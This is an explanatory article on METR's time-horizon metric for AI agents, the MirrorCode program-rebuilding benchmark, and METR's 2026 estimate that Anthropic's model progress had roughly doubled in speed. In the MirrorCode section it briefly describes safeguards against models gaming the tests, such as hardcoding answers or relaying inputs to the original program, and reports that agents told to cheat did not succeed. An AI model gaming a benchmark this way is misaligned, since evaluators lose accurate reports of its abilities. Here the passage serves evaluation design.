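Barnes told Filan that she wanted a continuous measure because it would give more warning time. She hoped for a "smooth y-axis" on which equal steps would mean the same thing at the bottom and the top, and suggested the time a task takes a human as one candidate. METR could then plot any dangerous ability against time, training compute or testers' effort, and see how quickly models were approaching a dangerous level. This reasoning applies to replication as much as to research. METR's announcement of the time horizon, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, likewise presented it as a way to make benchmarks more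 useful for forecasting, and did not limit it to AI R&D.

The change of concern made measuring trends more urgent, because if AI speeds up its own development, the time between a first warning and a dangerous model could shrink. Companies would then need to know earlier how close they were to a threshold. But a trend in how quickly models improve at tasks doesn't show how much of that improvement AI caused. Progress could also speed up because companies bought more chips or found a better training method. To separate these causes, researchers would have to measure how much faster people at AI companies work with AI than without it.

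Acceleration would also make the trend line a worse guide to the future. The forecast that models would go from five-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks in 21 months assumed that every doubling takes seven months. If the last doubling took seven months but AI's help with research makes each new one a fifth shorter than the one before, models would reach 40-hour tasks in about 14 months.

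## METR's time horizon, from timed tasks to a trend line

METR had been looking for something like Barnes's "smooth y-axis" since at least 2023. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, told the podcast Latent Space about an internal slide from that year with a sketch of a chart the group hoped to produce. The horizontal axis was time, computing power or some other resource, and the vertical axis was some measure, not yet chosen, of autonomous or dangerous abilities. The points rose to the right in a loose scatter. METR eventually chose human working time for the vertical axis, and when it plotted real models, the points lay much closer to a straight line than those on the slide.

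David Rein, one of the researchers who developed the time horizon, told Filan in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that because benchmarks saturate, anyone comparing a model from 2017 with one from 2025 had to judge how much harder the newer test was. Rein's team wanted a single measure that would apply to both models.

Rein also wanted to measure a kind of difficulty that hard exam questions miss. Models could solve Olympiad problems that very few people can, yet often failed at chores only slightly harder than booking a flight. METR times people who already have the relevant expertise, so rare knowledge adds little to a task's length. The length is closer to a measure of how many steps the task takes, although Rein called this idea speculative.

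Filan saw a drawback in measuring difficulty by time. People who can multiply 67 by 34 by hand need a couple of minutes, and people who can solve a simple differential equation may need about as long, so METR's scale would treat the two problems as equal even though the second seems harder. Rein replied that METR left out expertise deliberately, since other benchmarks already measure it. A time horizon therefore measures one kind of difficulty, and a model can improve at others without its time horizon getting longer.

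### Timing people at work

METR got most of its human data from two sets of tasks. The first, RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench), came out in November 2024 and has seven difficult, open-ended machine-learning tasks. In one, the solver gets a neural network whose embeddings have been shuffled, and has to work out how they were shuffled and repair the network. METR fixed the working time at about eight hours and scored the quality of the result. To turn the scores into passes and failures, it counted a model as passing if it at least matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

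In early 2025, the leading models usually fell short of this mark. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 passed every run of the embedding task, which Opus 4.5 had passed half the time. On a task about training a small chat model, the success rate rose from 0% with Opus 4.5 to 100% with Opus 4.6.

For the second set, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR instead fixed the goal and recorded how long people took to reach it. The tasks cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The contractors worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents. METR recorded the contractors' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid them bonuses for finishing a task and for being faster than others.

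The time-horizon paper uses 558 human attempts at RE-Bench and HCAST tasks, about 460 of them on HCAST. Only 286 succeeded. Attempts at some much shorter tasks bring the total to more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours. The short tasks took seconds each, so an average attempt at a RE-Bench or HCAST task must have lasted about four and a half hours. Because human attempts take this long, METR can't easily add hundreds of tasks.

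METR ignores people's failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. Rein acknowledged that a skilled person's failure is a sign the task is hard, but said METR would need more attempts per task to use this information well.

The human times predicted fairly well which tasks models could do, with models succeeding less often on longer tasks. Across all the tasks in the paper, the correlation between the logarithm of human time and the models' average success rate was −0.91. The average correlation between one model's results and another's was only 0.73. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of human time as a predictor, because averaging over many models removes much of the noise, but it gave METR good reason to use time as its unit.

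METR chose the tasks less systematically than it timed them. Its staff wrote some, and outsiders submitted others for payment. Becker said they aimed for economically valuable work relevant to autonomy and to AI R&D, which by then worried METR more than self-replication. For practical reasons, a program also had to be able to score most tasks. The tasks had to be fair to someone with the right skills but no background knowledge of the project, which rules out much of what people do in their jobs.

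### From success rates to a time horizon

Thomas Kwa and Ben West led the project that turned these data into a trend. They added a third set, Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), the short tasks for the earliest models. The table gives the number of tasks in the original version and in Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in January 2026.

| Set | Human time | Example | Original | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
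| SWAA | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data to another format (56 minutes) | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench | 8 hours | Repair scrambled embeddings | 7 | 5 |

METR staff timed themselves on the SWAA tasks, using a web page that stopped the clock when they chose an answer. The team wrote these tasks before seeing any model attempt them, so it could not pick ones that suited a particular model. GPT-2, from 2019, could handle so little text that METR gave it zero on HCAST and RE-Bench without testing it. That was a safe assumption, because the stronger GPT-3 also scored zero.

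For each model, METR then fits a curve of success rate against task length:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ln horizon − ln task length))).

This curve has the same S-shape as those behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. But Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR measures it by timing people on the tasks. As a result, METR's horizon is in minutes or hours instead of points on an arbitrary scale.

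The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the share of successes divided by the share of failures:

odds of success = (horizon ÷ task length)^slope.

Suppose a model succeeds at 89% of ten-minute tasks and 33% of tasks that take 2 hours 40 minutes. Its odds of success are about 8 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 2 on the long ones. The long tasks are 16 times as long and the odds are one-sixteenth as high, so the slope is 1. The horizon, where the odds are even, is therefore 8 times ten minutes, or 80 minutes.

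The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so this model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 80-minute 50% horizon, or 20 minutes. If the slope were 0.5, the 80% horizon would be five minutes. A model with a flatter curve can therefore have a long 50% horizon and still be unreliable at short tasks.

Real results don't lie exactly on such a curve, so METR finds the horizon and slope that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It also gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

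Finally, METR plots each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line. If a second model came out 14 months after the one in the example and had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, the horizon would have doubled twice from 80 minutes, or once every seven months.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always succeed at some of them and always fail at others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon estimate therefore depends heavily on which tasks are in the set.

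### The seven-month trend

The first version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, came out in March 2025 and estimated the doubling time at 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 171 to 249. A later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, included OpenAI's o3 and estimated 207 days, with an interval from 166 to 240. GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59 minutes and o3 110 minutes.

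The team calculated the intervals with a bootstrap, which shows how much a result depends on the particular data in the sample. They randomly resampled the task families, then the tasks within them, then the runs of each task, and refitted everything, repeating the process 10,000 times.

Individual models' horizons varied a lot between samples of tasks, but the slope of the trend line varied much less. If a sample happens to contain easier tasks, every model's horizon goes up, so the whole line moves up and its slope hardly changes. The team was therefore more confident about the pace of progress than about any one model's horizon.

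The longer record also made the trend more stable. METR's first attempt used only tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, with nine models from 2023 and 2024. It gave a doubling time of about six months, with very wide error bars, and the 2024 models alone gave about three months. SWAA extended the trend line back to 2019, and the longer line agreed reasonably well with the one from 2023 and 2024.

The trend also doesn't depend much on the 50% threshold. At 80%, the horizons are four to six times shorter (15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet), but the doubling time is almost the same. This is only partly independent evidence, though, because each model's 50% and 80% horizons come from the same two-parameter curve.

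Some of the improvement came from newer models recovering better from mistakes. The team read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of its runs, while o1 did so in only two. However, o1 gave up too early in half of its failed runs, possibly because the tasks it failed were harder.

Rein said the exponential growth was a robust finding about the past five years or so, but there were "big questions" about how well it would continue. The paper nevertheless includes a forecast of when models will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Going from one hour to 167 takes about 7.4 doublings, which is a little over four years at seven months each. The paper's central estimate is mid-2029. If progress followed the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, the date would probably be in 2027.

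The forecast has an 80% range about two years wide. This covers measurement error but not the possibility that the trend changes or that the tasks don't represent real work. The team thought most of the uncertainty came from those two possibilities.

### Version 1.1 and the ceiling

Time Horizon 1.1 used the same method on 228 tasks instead of 170. METR added longer tasks and removed some it had found to be flawed. The new set produced the 4.3-month doubling time for the years since 2023. At that rate, the time horizon grows about sevenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

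Becker had expected the slower trend to hold, and conceded that Claude Opus 4.5's result was evidence against this. But he found it hard to tell whether a jump above the trend line meant that progress had been unusually fast or that METR's tasks at that length might be unusually easy for models.

The new set was soon too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the larger set "nearly saturated". That month METR measured Claude Opus 4.6. Version 1.1 had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, according to Cotra, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably.

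METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, so more than half of that interval lies beyond anything METR had tested. Few tasks are longer than 12 hours, so the shape of the curve and a handful of results determine the estimate.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated the figure in several ways.

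| Change to the calculation | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that METR has published | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | Roughly 10 to 11 hours |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Roughly 8 hours, but very uncertain |

In the second row, a better record gives a shorter 50% horizon because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. When a strong model occasionally fails at trivial tasks, fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later. Without the failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls by a quarter while the 80% horizon nearly doubles.

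METR had made a related mistake itself. Until March 2026, its program included a penalty that made all the curves slightly too flat. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The drop to about seven hours in the third row comes almost entirely from a few RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. These tasks added nearly five hours to the estimate. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the published tasks, and METR thought the scores were genuine because the model also did well on similar optimisation tasks elsewhere.

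The last two rows reflect how uncertain the human times are. METR estimated that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks without a usable attempt, staff or experts guess the length, and 80% of these guesses are within a factor of four. Many of the longest recorded times are probably too high by chance, which would push up the horizons of the best models.

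All the figures in the table fall within the original confidence interval, and METR considered the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of method. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with the warning about measurements above 16 hours. It was the last model added before November, when Kinniment and colleagues published their update with much longer tasks.

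### Can a set of tasks carry a trend?

Over a long enough period, even large errors in individual horizons have little effect on the trend. The horizon doubled nearly 12 times between GPT-2's two seconds and o3's 110 minutes. If o3's horizon were really twice as long, there would be nearly 13 doublings, and the doubling time would be only about 8% shorter. One of the paper's main authors used the same reasoning in METR's list of the measure's limitations. He said it hardly mattered whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds, and that the important results were the slope and the rough date when the horizon reaches one month.

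Errors in the estimates matter more over short periods. Taken literally, the results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 imply that the time horizon doubles every two months. If the ratio between the two models' time horizons were wrong by a factor of two, the doubling time could be anything from about one month to more than nine. METR's estimates of the recent pace are much better because they use more than two models, but they have the same weakness. Tom Cunningham of METR pointed out that if the estimated lengths of the longer tasks are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

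*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) independently repeated METR's analysis, treating each human time as an uncertain estimate, and found the trend's slope more stable than the individual horizons. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

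The remaining risk is an error that grows or shrinks with task length, which would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler could not test for one such error, which would arise if more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short, and horizons would have grown faster than METR reported.

METR found an example of such a tilt when it applied its method to SWE-bench Verified. The people who estimated task lengths for that benchmark underestimated the easiest tasks compared with METR's contractors. This made weaker models' horizons too short and the trend too steep. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 104 days for the 2024 models on METR's own tasks in the paper's first version.

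#### Is a doubling always the same size?

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined whether each step up METR's chart is an equal gain in ability. They used METR's public results for 26 models on 228 tasks to estimate each task's difficulty from how the models did on it, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans. METR's method assumes that difficulty increases linearly with the logarithm of that time.

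The curve relating task length to difficulty for models was close to straight except between about two and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, meaning that longer tasks were hardly any harder. A model could therefore go from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both steps are tenfold. Allowing for the flat stretch improved predictions on tasks held back from the fit. It also moved some models' horizons outside METR's original confidence intervals, mainly horizons between two and 15 minutes.

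Lewis's objection to the Epoch Capabilities Index is similar, but researchers can test this one against the data. METR measures human time separately from the models' scores, so researchers can see if the relation between the two is uneven. The index has no outside measure to compare its scores with.

Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their estimates of ability without converting them to human time, the points were almost identical to METR's after rescaling. The line therefore seems to be a good record of how ability has changed, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. But they saw no reason to expect new, longer tasks to follow the straight-line relation. Another flat stretch above 30 hours would make progress look faster than it was, and a steep one would make it look slower.

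#### Tidy tasks

Critics also object that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. METR checked this by scoring its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources, unfamiliar situations and the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. METR thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

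Models did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But models improved at a similar rate on tidier and messier tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups. This suggests that using tidy tasks overstates the time horizons but not how fast they grow, at least up to a messiness score of 8. METR had no tasks in the range where it would place a research paper, so the result may not hold there.

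The contractors' lack of background knowledge makes the horizons longer too. METR had contractors fix five real problems in its own software, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' success rates matched the predictions from their horizons when task length was based on the contractors' times, but were lower than predicted when it was based on the maintainers' times.

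METR has also applied the method to other fields and found similar exponential trends. The horizons were about the same for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen. A critical article in Transformer argued that the other benchmarks have many of the same faults, including guessed task lengths and unrealistic tasks, and that the leading companies train their models intensively for all of them. If so, the trends might agree partly because they share errors.

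METR concedes part of this in its list of limitations. To write tests that don't overestimate real performance, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which is hard. In OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price should roughly indicate how many hours it takes, but price had no relation to how often models succeeded. METR's author said he still didn't know why.

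A 50% horizon also doesn't show which jobs people can safely hand over to a model. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. The author estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, so its measured 99% horizon would be zero. METR has 228 tasks across all lengths.

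#### Extending the line

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four different growth models to the data from version 1.1. The models matched the existing measurements about equally well but made very different predictions. METR's own curve comparisons favour an exponential over a straight line, but can't show how long the exponential will last.

It is also somewhat unclear what a very long horizon would mean. METR requires a task to be a single connected piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task. Cotra noted that this condition becomes harder to meet as tasks get longer. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test, but a month-long software project often goes better when a team splits it up.

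If every long project were made up of shorter ones, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work together on projects of any size. The difference between a one-month and a one-year horizon would then mean little. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. A colleague suggested measuring long tasks by the days a large team would need instead of the hours one person would need.

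Precise instructions can make long tasks easier too. In March 2026, Cotra thought agents could already complete some very precisely specified software projects that would take a person more than 100 hours. Her example was a C compiler, which turns C code into instructions a computer can run. By then, METR and Epoch AI were building MirrorCode, their joint benchmark of long coding tasks.

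## MirrorCode, a benchmark the two groups built together

METR funded MirrorCode with a grant and developed it jointly with Epoch AI, as Rein announced on 10 April 2026. Rein, who had worked on METR's time horizon, wrote the benchmark with Tom Adamczewski and David Owen of Epoch AI. Adamczewski was the main engineer. Epoch AI now tests new models on MirrorCode and publishes the results. METR has no models of its own to rank, unlike OpenAI, which paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark that would rank OpenAI's models.

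METR needed more long tasks, but its old method of making them was slow. Timing people on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks had taken several researcher-years, and the data were still incomplete. To time someone on a two-week task, METR would have to pay a skilled engineer for two weeks, and the attempt might still fail.

Adamczewski wanted a kind of task that he could keep making harder without changing the set-up. On Epoch AI's podcast, the host suggested that MirrorCode was meant as a second set of tasks for METR's time horizon. Adamczewski didn't confirm this directly, but explained that if the task is always to rebuild an existing program, the program can have ten lines of code or tens of millions, like the core of the Linux operating system. He had expected the benchmark to be very hard for AI, but he cared less about when models would saturate it than about whether they can build any software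 specified precisely enough.

### Rebuilding a program without seeing its code

All the programs run from the command line, where the user types a command and the program outputs text. Adamczewski gives the very simple example of dirname, which prints the folder part of a file's address. If the user enters /home/ana/notes.txt, it prints /home/ana.

The model gets the program's documentation, some example inputs and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the source code or download ready-made components. If the documentation is unclear, the model can run the program to find out what it does, for example by giving dirname a file path that ends in a slash. It then writes its own version in a programming language the testers choose. A scoring tool lets it check its work against the visible tests before it submits.

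After the model submits its program, the testers' software runs it on hundreds or thousands of tests and compares its output with the original's. The text must match exactly, including error messages. Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the program passes every test.

The testers hide an average of 34% of the tests from the model, because a model that saw them all could write a program that just stored the right answers. They also score the model's code in a separate environment without the original program, so the code can't pass its inputs to the original. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded with the current set-up.

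The 25 programs include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, programming language interpreters, and cryptography and compression software. Ten are in the small class and 15 in the medium and large classes. The rebuilt versions can be written in any of six programming languages. The developers have published 22 of the programs, which makes 132 combinations of program and language, and keep the other three private.

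The number of lines in the original code is only a rough guide to difficulty. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, Apple's configuration language Pkl has 61,000 lines, while a tool that only selects and reorders table columns has 87,000.

The tasks also had to be fair. Models see none of the tests in ProgramBench, a similar benchmark, and one program's hidden tests use two commands that its documentation doesn't mention. A model would have little chance of discovering them. MirrorCode's developers spent much of their time removing programs with this kind of problem.

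An engineer who tried some MirrorCode tasks by hand found exact copying very hard and doubted they had ever reached a perfect score. Most programs have bugs, and a faithful copy has to reproduce them. The engineer sometimes had to spoil a clean design to match the original's wrong answers.

METR's usual method for setting a task's length counts only successful attempts, so it could not have used these. The developers instead estimated how long the work would take a human. Before the release, Adamczewski said these estimates were guesses not based on data. He called his own guess of several weeks for one 16,000-line program "extremely speculative".

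### From the first results to the leaderboard

The April results covered four programs. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The developers believe this would take a human engineer without AI between 2 and 17 weeks. In their wider tests, the model rebuilt almost every program up to gotree's size, around 15 to 20 of them. It failed to complete Pkl within the limit of one billion tokens, which cost $550.

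By the full launch in June, Claude Opus 4.7 could rebuild gotree in 14 hours for $251, or about $3 per hour of human work if the shortest estimate of the human time is right. Under the benchmark's own rule, however, this rebuild was a failure. Rein, Adamczewski and Owen explain in a footnote that the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on a rarely used command for changing date annotations. They considered the result near-perfect, which seems fair for a toolkit that someone wants to use.

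Requiring a perfect score can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a program has 1,000 tests and a model's version has the same independent chance of failing each one. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the version will pass every test 37% of the time. If it falls to 1 in 10,000, that figure rises to 90%, although the average share of tests passed hardly changes. Real tests aren't independent, because one bug can cause many failures, but the effect is similar.

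The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that, at the benchmark's launch, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Even when models failed a task, they typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

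The developers gave models much more computing time than most coding benchmarks do. Many such benchmarks limit each attempt to about $1 to $10, even for work that would take a person weeks. One MirrorCode run, on one of the largest programs, lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Newer models were not always cheaper to run. GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

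The results look better when pooled across models. According to Clark, at least one run was perfect for 17 of the 25 programs, and the best run passed more than 99% of the tests for another four. Models had the most trouble with ruff, which checks and formats Python code. They also struggled with part of a mathematics package and with a library that checks whether emails are authentic.

Reports differ on whether any model solved the largest programs. The Decoder reported that none did, but the launch paper, as Clark quotes it, lists Pkl among the programs that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt. This may be because Opus 4.7's version of Pkl fell slightly short of a perfect score, as its version of gotree did.

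The programs are open source, so models may also have seen the original code in training. The developers screened for signs of memorisation. Models solved several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the successes, though the developers could not rule out that it helped.

A reader of the launch announcement by Bogaart and colleagues made a different objection. The reader argued that most of the programs are collections of standard functions that a model can write one at a time, with plenty of examples in its training data. The reader considered a score of 56% unimpressive because the model had the documentation, the original program and a huge budget. The developers say that a model without the source code has to work out a structure for the whole program. Both points can be true, and the amount of structure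 a program needs probably varies a lot between a table tool and an interpreter.

Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses a harder set of programs and a different budget.

| | June 2026 launch | Current leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
| Languages for the new version | All six for small and medium programs | Two per program, generally Go and Ada |
| Tokens per attempt | 1 billion, except on large programs | 10 billion |
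| Time limit | None | 7 days |

Each model makes three attempts at each of the 30 combinations of program and language, for a total of 90 runs. The 19-day run would have exceeded the new time limit.

Epoch AI warns that leaderboard scores aren't directly comparable with those from the launch. If every program counts equally, a model that solves all ten small programs and four of the other 15 would score 56% on the full set (14 of 25) but only 27% without the small programs (4 of 15). The larger token budget could push the score back up. Anyone who put both sets of scores on one chart could therefore mistake the effect of the rule changes for a difference in ability.

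### Why METR could not simply extend its chart

After the April results, critics asked why METR had not added more long tasks to its time-horizon set, since it had the money. A METR staff member replied that money was not the only obstacle to making long tasks, and that METR was working on more of them, giving MirrorCode as an example. But MirrorCode's tasks turned out to be less representative of those already in the set, and models seemed to have partly saturated the benchmark while it was still in development.

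Adamczewski had noticed the saturation too. In the podcast, recorded before the release, he said models could already do many of the tasks from the project's early phase. He concluded that benchmark makers can underestimate AI progress even when they think they have allowed for it. He also thought a few more full-time engineers would have sped up the work.

Saturation is less of a problem for a benchmark than for a trend line. Epoch AI's Greg Burnham argued in the same podcast that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is useful, because it shows what they can do. MirrorCode's early results, for example, showed that models could finish some coding projects that would probably take a person weeks, which few people could have known from tests with a $10 limit. But to extend its chart, METR needs tasks that the best models, including future ones, will still often fail.

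The staff member did not explain how the tasks differed from METR's own, but MirrorCode's design suggests some answers. In March 2026, METR described its tasks as coming from about 80 families, with at most 20 tasks in each. MirrorCode has 25 programs, but the job is the same for every program. If METR treated them as one family, its weighting would count them only as much as five unrelated tasks.

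The job also suits models unusually well. The original program provides a complete specification, and the model can check its progress with the scoring tool. Adamczewski thought this was why models could keep working productively for so long.

Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon gives an idea of how large this advantage might be. At 40 hours a week, 2 to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 hours. If the slope of METR's curve is 1, as in the earlier example, a model with a 12-hour horizon should succeed at an 80-hour task about 13% of the time and at a 680-hour task about 2% of the time. Yet Opus 4.6 rebuilt almost every program up to gotree's size. If its horizon were 66 hours, the top of METR's range, it would succeed at an 80-hour task about 45% of the time. The human times could also be much too high. But part of the gap is probably because models are better at this kind of work than at METR's other tasks.

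If METR had added all 25 programs at full weight, they would have outnumbered its 19 other tasks of more than eight hours. The short tasks would then have measured how well models do a mixture of work, while the long tasks would mostly have measured how well they copy programs. Horizons could have jumped when models reached the long tasks, even if progress on other work continued at the same pace.

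The same doubt applies to other very long coding tasks. A commenter on the post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* did not expect such impressive results on work that would be hard to give to a huge team that knows little about the project. Such a team could rebuild many of MirrorCode's programs one command at a time, but it would be much less useful for deciding what a new program should do.

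Even if the tasks had been more varied, METR would have had trouble placing them on its chart. The range for gotree, from 2 to 17 weeks, covers about three doublings, or about 13 months of progress at METR's recent pace. If guesses for long programs were consistently too high, they would also make the trend line too steep.

Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially when longer tasks are added to a set. These plots can show whether longer tasks are harder for models in the way METR's curve assumes, but not whether the human times are right if nobody has measured them.

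The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't need human times, so it can include MirrorCode without this difficulty. But its points don't show whether a model could do work that takes a programmer a month.

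## METR's two reports of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report that used a version of Epoch AI's measure of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. On 20 November, it released a capability update based on its own way of measuring progress, with a new time-horizon chart, much longer tasks and some tasks that a program can't score.

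### Inside Anthropic

Public test scores can't show whether AI is speeding up its own development, so METR needed data from inside a company. A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

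The material also included benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR statement quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could say that Anthropic had removed information and whether its findings depended on it. METR was able to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

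It is hard to know how much the missing evidence would add. METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

### Anthropic's version of the index

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. Anthropic describes AECI as a fork (an adapted copy) of Epoch AI's index in the Claude Opus 5 system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both indexes.

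AECI uses different data, however. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method. Anthropic adds Epoch AI's public data, but few results connect the two collections, so a score of 160 on AECI is not equivalent to 160 on the public index. Outsiders can rerun Epoch AI's calculation but not Anthropic's.

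Anthropic had begun to need such an index because its tests of AI research skills were becoming too easy for its models. Claude Opus 5 beat the top human threshold on all but two of the company's automated tasks. One task was to speed up a piece of code. Opus 5 achieved a 449-fold speed-up, and Anthropic treats a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours of human work. The company still reports these results but no longer uses them to argue that a model is below its risk threshold.

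To look for acceleration, an analyst splits the scores at a chosen point, fits a straight line to each part, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, gives the recent slope as about 29 points a year, which implies that Anthropic's scores had been rising by about 15 points a year before then.

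METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which doesn't account for every reasonable way to do the analysis. Other ways of doing it gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

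One of these choices was to include models from all developers, which lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so comparing its models with theirs could hide some of its progress.

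METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and progress on less clearly defined work may have been slower. News reports made the finding sound broader. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before.

METR compared two rates of growth, so the estimate also depends on each point on the index representing the same gain in ability. Gregory Lewis's objection to the ECI therefore applies to AECI too.

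### One large jump or a faster trend?

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first in a new family of larger models. It scored 5.8 points above the trend line for Anthropic's earlier leading models, a gap equal to about five months of progress at their rate of 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model from a family of smaller models, was only one point above the line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos result, examined whether the jump was a temporary boost or the start of a faster trend.

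A single jump can look like a faster trend. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, and halfway through the year a larger model adds another six. The gain that year is 21 points, or 1.4 times the usual amount, even though the pace was the same before and after the jump. An analyst can tell the difference only from later models, whose scores should again rise by 15 points a year, from a higher starting point, if there was only a single jump.

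The unreleased models extend the record beyond Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz thought that someone who saw only the public models could still argue for a one-time jump. The unreleased models make that argument hard to defend, and they raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to about 1.9.

In its report, METR argues against a jump as the only explanation. But dprkay found that a large jump at Mythos followed by a smaller change in slope also fits the data quite well. In that fit, progress is 1.63 times as fast after the jump as before it. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones, and dprkay took them to be different versions of those public models. If so, they add less independent evidence than two separate models would.

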